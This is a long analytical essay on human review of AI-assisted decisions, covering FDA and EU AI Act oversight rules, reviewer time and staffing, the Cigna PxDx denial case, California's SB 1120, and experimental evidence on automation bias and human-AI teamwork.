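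Doctors can also lack time when the decision isn't urgent. In one of the FDA's exempt examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The doctor gets a short summary of each study and access to the full reports. If the ranking is based on 12 studies and each takes 20 minutes to read, checking them all takes four hours. A doctor with a 20-minute appointment will probably read only the summaries. Because the FDA assumes that the intended doctor has enough time, the software may qualify for the exemption even though most of its users rely mainly on the ranking.

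The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. These tests should include wrong recommendations, as some experiments with physicians do, because a doctor may understand an explanation and still miss that the advice is wrong.

### When the model is opaque

The fourth criterion doesn't exclude complex or proprietary models. A developer can describe a neural network's training data, general method and results in clinical studies without being able to explain exactly how it reached a particular score. That description helps a doctor decide how far to trust the tool in general, but it is less useful for deciding whether the score is right for the man with asthma.

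The FDA also expects the doctor to have information about the patient and the main variables behind a recommendation. For this patient, the tool might list his heart rate, lactate and white cell count. All three are abnormal, so the explanation would make the wrong score more convincing. If the model is opaque, the list may also be only an estimate of which variables influenced the score.

The doctor needs the drug chart, which the score does not take into account. A "medicines not considered" note would therefore be more useful than a longer explanation of the algorithm. Developers might add such notes in response to the FDA's recommendation to point out unknowns and missing data, if they apply it to information the tool never uses as well as to gaps in its usual inputs.

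A doctor can also judge an opaque score independently by examining the patient and reading the patient's chart before looking at the score. Under the counterfactual test, the doctor holds the final decision if the drug chart would have led them to reject the advice, even if they don't know how the model works. Independent judgment is harder when the software analyses something the doctor can't interpret alone, such as a complex genetic pattern. Such software is a device under the first criterion, however well the developer explains it.

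## What the reviewer must know, be able to do and have time for

A welfare office that uses design C, D or E will have to meet the AI Act's rules on human oversight, because all three designs are high-risk. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses and staffs it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to carry out. In design D, the provider might build a screen that shows the payslip next to the recommendation, and instruct the office to have an officer read each file before signing.

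The office has to follow those instructions. But the European Commission's *Article 26* page also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the office chooses how many officers do the reading. A provider could narrow this gap by writing a minimum time per file into the instructions, but it has little reason to, because a competitor's product without the minimum would seem cheaper.

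Article 14 requires only that the system enable reviewers to do certain things. A provider could therefore comply fully even if an officer signs eighty refusals without reading them. Whether anyone had broken the law would depend on whether the office met its duties under Article 26.

### The five abilities in Article 14

An officer using design D has to understand what the system can and can't do well enough to notice when something is wrong. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help much, because even if the system is right 98% of the time, the officer doesn't know which files are in the other 2%. An officer who knew that the system dates income by when the money reached the bank would go straight to the payslip.

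The officer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 mentions this particularly for advisory systems, which give information or recommendations to people who decide. But awareness is a modest requirement, because an officer can define automation bias correctly and still sign a wrong refusal.

Interpreting the output correctly matters most in design C. A fraud score of 78 could mean a 78% chance of fraud, or it could mean that the applicant scored higher than 78% of the others. If only 1% of applicants commit fraud, an applicant whose 78 has the second meaning is almost certainly honest. A recommendation is easier to read, but the officer still needs to know what it is based on. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests using counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. An explanation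 such as "Grant, if there were no April income" would show the officer which fact to check.

When a system only advises, the reviewer's most important ability is to disregard, override or reverse its output, or to decide not to use the system at all. In design D, the officer protects the woman who lost her warehouse job by overriding the recommendation. The officer's understanding of the system helps her only if it leads to an override.

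Article 14 also requires that a person be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. This does little for her in design D, where no letter goes out without a signature. It matters far more in design E, where the office has to think about what "safe" means. If stopping the system shuts down the officers' screens but leaves the 24-hour clocks running, the refusals will still go out.

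Stopping design D can still help later applicants. If an officer notices that the system keeps misreading late wages, the office could switch off its recommendations until the provider fixes the fault. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. AESIA adds that there should be a plan for carrying on without the system. An office that cut its staff when it bought the tool may not have enough people to do so.

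### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires a minimum number of reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These areas include many of the bodies most likely to use such software.

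The word "separately" is important. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews what the first one decided, from a parallel check, in which neither knows the other's answer. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, 20% will still get through, as many as with one reviewer.

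Even when two reviewers check in parallel, more than 4% of false matches usually get past both, because some faces fool everyone. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches, one false match in ten is a lookalike that no reviewer would catch, and their other misses are independent, about 11% will get past both. The figure would be 4% if all their misses were independent.

Article 14 does not require a second officer for a welfare refusal. An office could still use one for a sample of cases, as long as the second officer doesn't see the first one's answer or the system's recommendation.

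### Competence, training, authority and support

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for a case, but not whether that person knows the rule on late wages.

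In design D, a competent reviewer can decide the claim without the system. Training then has to cover the system itself. The EDPS recommends including cases in which the system's recommendations were wrong, citing research that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. AESIA wants the training to end with an assessment of what reviewers have learned.

The Act's general rule on training is weaker. As amended in July 2026, Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy, but according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they needn't guarantee a particular level for any individual. If design B falls outside the high-risk category, this is the Act's only training requirement for officers who rely on its summaries.

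Reviewers may be formally allowed to override a system but find it difficult or unwise to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override its choice, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

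Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even though, according to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to override it. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many didn't do so properly, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An office that measures its officers by files closed per day should expect the same problem. Counting refusals that are later overturned would at least give officers a reason to look for the payslip.

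Support is the vaguest of the four requirements in Article 26. It could include a colleague to ask, a working search function or a manager who backs an unpopular override. The article never mentions time for review, which would fit most naturally under support.

### Testing the oversight of design D

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking whether oversight meets the law. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether there is a stop button and whether the reviewer has been trained. Or researchers can watch reviewers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist is cheap, but an office can satisfy every item on it even if its reviewers miss every error. Measuring performance costs much more and requires people trained to run such studies.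 Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

Each ability in Article 14 can be turned into a test for design D, but an officer could pass any one of these tests and still sign a wrong refusal.

| Ability | A possible test | How an officer could pass and still fail the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | Pick out the files that the system is likely to get wrong | Knows the weak spots but has no time to look for them |
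| Stay aware of automation bias | Review files that include planted wrong recommendations | Looks harder than usual because it is a test |
| Interpret the output | Explain what the recommendation is based on | Explains it correctly but doesn't open the file |
| Disregard or override | Override a dummy case and check that the payment would go out | Could override, but has a manager who dislikes it |
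| Stop the system | Hold a drill in which officers carry on without it | Stops it only after signing that day's refusals |

An office can get closest to the counterfactual test by planting errors. AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode. One of its examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should get. The test makes the system suggest an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot and correct the mistake.

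The test must also include correct recommendations. If 20 of its 100 files contain wrong advice, an officer who overrides everything will catch all 20 errors but also reject 80 correct recommendations, so the office needs to count wrongful overrides as well as missed errors.

Small tests are also imprecise. If an officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The office could easily reach 200 by pooling the results of ten officers, but the rate would then describe the team rather than any one officer.

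A bigger problem is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Planting errors during real work can avoid this. Airport security does so with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. It inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments while staff are screening X-ray images, and staff then learn whether they spotted the threat. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one.

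Both positions are reasonable, and they may differ because they assume different kinds of planted case. Planting a wrong recommendation in a real applicant's file would put her benefit at risk. Adding a fictional applicant to the live queue, with the letter and payment blocked, would harm nobody as long as the block works. Reviewing 20 such files a month at ten minutes each would take an officer a little over three hours.

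### Reasons and override rates

AESIA recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. If it recorded only the final decision, nobody could tell whether the person had agreed with the system or overridden it. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if an applicant takes eight months to find out what happened.

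The office could also make officers record their reasons. If it requires reasons only for overriding the assessment, agreeing becomes the easier choice, so it should require reasons for both or for neither. A good reason refers to something in the file, such as "payslip shows wages earned in March", because a second officer can check it. "Agree with assessment" doesn't show that the officer reviewed the case, and a longer paragraph may not be better evidence, since an officer can get a chatbot to write one in seconds.

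Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the 98% agreement rate in the two invented offices, this figure proves little on its own.

An office can learn more by comparing override rates than by looking at a single rate. If it assigns files at random and one officer overrides 40 recommendations in 1,000 while another overrides none, they can't both be reviewing the files well. If everybody's override rate drops from 3% in the morning to 0.5% after four o'clock, with similar files all day, fatigue is a likely explanation. Fatigue matters because self-control is one of four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight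 of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives the others as the power to intervene, enough knowledge, and the motivation to do the job properly.

All of these tests have limits. Planting an error requires knowing the right answer, which is easy for a March payslip but much harder for a judgement about whether somebody has tried hard enough to find work. Results can also go out of date when the provider updates the model or the office hires new staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Scoring the reviewer does not measure this directly. The office would have to compare what happens to applicants with and without the reviewer.

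A European standard on human oversight may eventually settle some of this. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it seems more likely to help the provider design a screen than to help the welfare office decide how many files an officer can review in a day.

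### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A well-known example of reviewers spending too little time on each case comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the American insurer Cigna. The system flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. The journalists reported that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

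The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of almost 90 doctors over the same two months. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds, which suggests that the doctors weren't looking at individual claims at all.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, relatively cheap procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anybody care. That last point is fair, but when a claim is denied after a test, the patient gets the bill. And a doctor can read very little in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software counts as AI.

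Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors actually worked.

PxDx has the same structure as design D. The doctors were gates, with the competence and formal authority to say no, but if the figures are right, they had no chance of finding a reason to do so.

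### California's answer

California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows health insurers to use AI, algorithms or other software when they review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

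The law would apply to a system like PxDx whether or not it is AI. It also covers reviews after treatment, which addresses Cigna's other defence. Insurers can still let software approve claims by itself, so the law requires a clinician's time only when a decision could go against the patient.

But it sets no minimum review time. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has plainly not considered 50 medical histories. A doctor who spends 40 seconds on each is harder to challenge, since reviewing a request for a cheap blood test for a healthy patient may not take much longer. The UK regulator's criteria for meaningful involvement don't specify how much time is enough either.

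### How many reviewers 10,000 cases need

An office or insurer can work out in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month and a full-time reviewer has about 140 hours a month left for reading files after meetings, training and leave.

| Time per case | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 1.2 |
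| 5 minutes | 833 | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | 18 |

In one minute, an officer can read the recommendation and perhaps half a page of the file. In five minutes, the officer could compare the income entries with the payslips. Fifteen minutes would leave time to phone the applicant about a discrepancy.

Much of the pressure on reviewers comes from the potential savings in staff. If officers took 20 minutes per case before the office bought design D, it needed about 24 of them. Careful review at 15 minutes per case still takes 18 officers, so the tool saves six salaries. At one minute per case, it saves more than 22. Most of the possible savings therefore come from officers not reading the cases, which is in effect what a provider is promising when it promises to cut staff by 90%.

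Small claims make this worse. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $37.50. An insurer that properly reviewed claims for a $30 test would lose money even if it denied every one. It would do better to pay such claims automatically, which California's law allows, than to pay a doctor to sign denials without reading them.

Reviewers who can't check everything have to choose what to check. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, 12 participants got 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

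The welfare office could do something similar by spending its review time on refusals. If 3,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are refusals, six officers would have almost 17 minutes for each, but no time to check for grants that are too low. Focusing on files that the system marks as uncertain is riskier, because the system may treat the April income as certain.

A regulator could make the same calculation from an office's payroll and caseload, which are harder to fake than a log of reasons. If the result is 30 seconds per case, the officers can't have read most of the files, whatever they recorded. If it is 15 minutes, they had time to, but the regulator would have to test them with planted errors or review a sample of decided files to find out whether they did.

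## Whether people catch the errors in AI advice

An officer with fifteen minutes for each file can still miss a wrong recommendation or override a sound one. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors only if officers correct more errors than they introduce.

### When review reduces the number of errors

Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in a share *e* of cases. Officers catch a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the sound advice. If there are only two possible outcomes, such as grant and refuse, review reduces the number of errors only if

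*c × e > f × (1 − e)*

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 10%, *c* = 40% and *f* = 5%, the system makes 100 errors. The officers catch 40 of them but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, so the office ends up with 105 errors, five more than if it had followed the system every time.

A low rate of wrongful overrides can do this much damage because systems usually give far more sound advice than wrong advice. In the table, that rate stays at 5% while the quality of the system varies.

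| Wrong advice in 1,000 cases | Sound advice wrongly overturned | Share of errors officers must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | Impossible |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 300 | 35 | 12% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% |

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for review to reduce errors. If the system is wrong in only 20 cases, even officers who caught every error would introduce 49 new ones. Officers who caught 40% of the errors would have to overturn fewer than 1% of the correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors.

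The formula counts all errors equally, which an office may not want to do. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations in the first example are refusals. The officers then correct 40 wrongful refusals and pay 45 people who aren't owed benefit. An office that considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the officers.

The formula also compares human review only with following the AI's advice without review. But an office might want to know whether its officers do better with the advice than without it. A good experiment would measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together.

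### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether doctors notice when an AI system gets worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, used AI recommendations to help them classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited the recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten.

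Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI misjudged one recording in ten and participants misjudged almost two in ten, so review nearly doubled the errors. In the later blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided baseline.

In the last block, where every correct answer meant overriding the AI, participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

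Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation. The researchers expected this to help, but it made no difference overall, and in the last block this group did worse than the other (52% against 65%). Their first answers had stayed about as accurate as before, which means many participants must have given up a correct answer. Their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI because its reported accuracy was so high. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

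The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Most real systems fail less abruptly, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient. But that doctor would have less time and might have had good results from the system for months.

A welfare officer may find errors easier to spot in one respect, because a payslip can plainly contradict a recommendation, while a clinician who hears a faint heart murmur can more easily doubt their own judgment.

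### People who give advice too little weight

Reviewers can also resist advice they should take. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

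Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and the screen showed how many points an applicant gained or lost for being a man or a woman.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Those without an AI tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among participants with the fair AI, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

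Yet the participants didn't defer much to the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's small influence on each decision was still enough to change which group lost out.

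Many participants also may not have seen the discriminatory advice as an error. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants had performed, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An instruction to "check the AI's advice" would not have settled whether they should sacrifice some accuracy for equal treatment.

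Judges seem to resist advice too. Two randomised trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American judges use when deciding whether to release an arrested person or require cash bail. It estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and comes with a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which covered 1,891 first arrests. Decisions matched the AI recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 76% when the judge had. Seeing it didn't significantly change how often judges were wrong. Following the recommendations alone tended to give worse results than the judges' decisions, largely because more people would have been given cash bail they didn't need. These are interim results, but they suggest that the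 judges protected defendants from overly harsh recommendations, and that seeing the recommendations did little to improve the judges' own decisions.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were harsher than the score. Its figures imply that when the score recommended release without bail, judges who saw it followed it 28% of the time, and would have made the same decision about 20% of the time without it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crimes. The score generally looks better the more importance one gives to avoiding unnecessary bail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of such tools, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

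Radiologists can give AI advice too little weight or too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an AI that outperformed most of them, but on average they got no more accurate because they gave its output too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists correct advice on ten mammograms to build trust, and then wrong advice on 12 of the next 40. When the advice was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The advice came from a simulated system that was wrong unusually often, so the experiment shows how much deference can reduce accuracy but doesn't measure how often that happens in practice.

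### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons and sources, which may make wrong answers more convincing. An early trial found a different problem, which was that access to a model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this 2024 trial, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

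More recent trials have found clearer gains. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 answers, they corrected 110 errors and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

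CORA clearly helped the physicians, but it is less clear that their review improved on its answers. The study's counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. CORA alone made 92 errors, while the physicians using it made 128. The physicians caught 34% of its errors but rejected about 10% of its correct answers, which fails the formula's test by a wide margin.

This comparison may make CORA look better than it is. The questions came from public test sets that could have been in the underlying model's training data, and there were no patients to examine. The same model correctly answered only 62% of open-ended questions on newer case reports, even when it could search for sources.

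Physicians resisted wrong advice much more often when no citation seemed to support it. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and some errors may be both easier to find support for and harder to spot. But a source that seems to support a false claim is probably worse than no source, at least for a reader who already has the right answer.

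People who agree with an AI's wrong answer may have reached the same answer without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while those who didn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference could reflect over-reliance, but it wasn't statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

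Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Doctors whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

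Newer models should make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials. That is good for patients, but according to the formula, a reviewer will also find it harder to improve on the model.

### When people and AI together do better than either

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that they could compare studies with different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

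The average combines very different results. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination of people and AI beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in that analysis shows the contrast clearly because the researchers changed the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the accuracy of the AI advice the same.

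| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 items both in telling birds apart and in spotting fake reviews. With its advice, people who could tell birds apart reduced this to 10, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews increased it to 31. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which would explain why accurate advice alone doesn't lead to accurate decisions.

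Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI alone.

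The new analysis changes the advice one might draw from the old one. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor a division of labour made a significant difference, though only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 analysis, both were associated with larger gains over people alone, and a division of labour was also associated with better results relative to the stronger partner. The studies varied widely, so these associations don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, with only small checks by the authors.

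There are recent successes too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, raised their performance by 16 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o raised it by 24. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

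In the successful cases, the person seems to have contributed something the AI lacked, such as an eye for birds or a way to use an incomplete answer. The system can only process what is in the file, but a welfare officer can phone the woman who lost her warehouse job and ask when she earned her last wages. An officer who rereads the same file and gives a second opinion has much less to add, unless the system is bad at reading files.

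### Explanations, delays and judging first

Showing reviewers an explanation is the most popular remedy for automation bias, but the evidence for it is mixed. The association in the 2026 meta-analysis is with overall performance, which can improve even if people get worse at rejecting wrong advice. The citations in the CORA study had both effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Counterfactual explanations, which AESIA suggests, may do better because they point to a fact the reviewer can check.

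Another option is to make people wait before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a waiting period alongside other designs meant to make people think, such as asking for a decision before showing the advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people tended to dislike the ones that helped them most.

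However, more time may not be enough. An officer given a delay may not use it to open the file. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of AI-supported assessments, whether or not they were under time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

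Asking reviewers for an independent judgement before they saw the AI's advice didn't help in the heart-sound trial, although having a view to defend seems as if it should help. The experts in the tumour study also gave their own estimate first. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the treatment-relevant threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong.

Other trials suggest the order may not matter much. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which weighing the AI's output alongside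 one's own assessment worked better than handing the case from one to the other.

An officer who judges a case before seeing the system's answer can still wrongly change that judgment afterward. To prevent this, an office could lock the officer's first decision and send any disagreement with the system to a second officer, who sees neither answer. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the first officer in 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26% of cases and are both wrong in 2%. If the second officer gets 90% of the disagreements right, the final error rate is 4.6%, less than half the system's 10%. This requires 260 extra reviews per 1,000 cases.

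As with two reviewers of a face match, the officer's and the system's errors won't be fully independent in practice. If the first officer is right in 80% of cases overall but also errs in 40% of the cases the system gets wrong, the final error rate rises to about 6%. That is still an improvement, and it doesn't depend on anyone having the confidence to contradict the system.

Reviewing fewer cases may also help. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, has proposed letting the AI handle cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 errors, suppose 80 of the errors are among the 200 cases where the system is least confident. Officers who review only those 200, with the same skill as before, catch 32 errors and add six. That leaves 74 errors in total, compared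 with 105 when they reviewed everything.

This works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which may not be the case for late wages. An officer would still need to examine the refusals the system is confident about, or at least a random sample of them if the law allows it.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and used this kind of evidence to argue that they can do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable.

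His argument starts by observing that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. This seems to describe the policies accurately. A law that requires a reviewer to be able to override wrong advice would make little sense if lawmakers thought reviewers couldn't recognise it. Reviewers may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as hearing the applicant out, but a policy that presents review as protection against errors still relies on the assumption.

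Green argues from the evidence that people generally fail to perform the oversight that policies expect of them. The experiments since 2022 support a weaker claim, that oversight sometimes works but it is hard to predict where. Participants in the heart-sound trial missed many errors but did better than the AI once it became unreliable, the Dane County judges did better than the risk score alone would have, and people who knew birds well corrected most of the AI's mistakes. Even the weaker claim is a serious problem for a law that mandates oversight everywhere without requiring evidence that it works.

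Officials may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected or sent back for repair if they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. The European Commission's draft exemption for a summariser of medical reports may be an example, because it relies partly on an official's check. But the same draft does not count such a check in favour of tools that recommend decisions. Examples alone can't show how often a promise of review has changed a decision to buy a tool.

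A critic of Green could say that review is better than nothing. Suppose a tool is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and officers catch 40% of the errors but overturn 5% of the sound advice. They miss 180 errors and add 35, which leaves 215 wrong decisions, so abolishing review would give 85 more people the wrong decision. Green would presumably answer that no office should use a tool that leaves 215 people with the wrong decision. If an office will use the tool regardless, the critic is right that review helps. But Green is right about an office that would have refused to buy the tool without the promise of a reviewer.

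Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review, rather than simply remove the reviewers. He also thinks current policies let agencies and vendors shift blame for a tool's failures to front-line staff.

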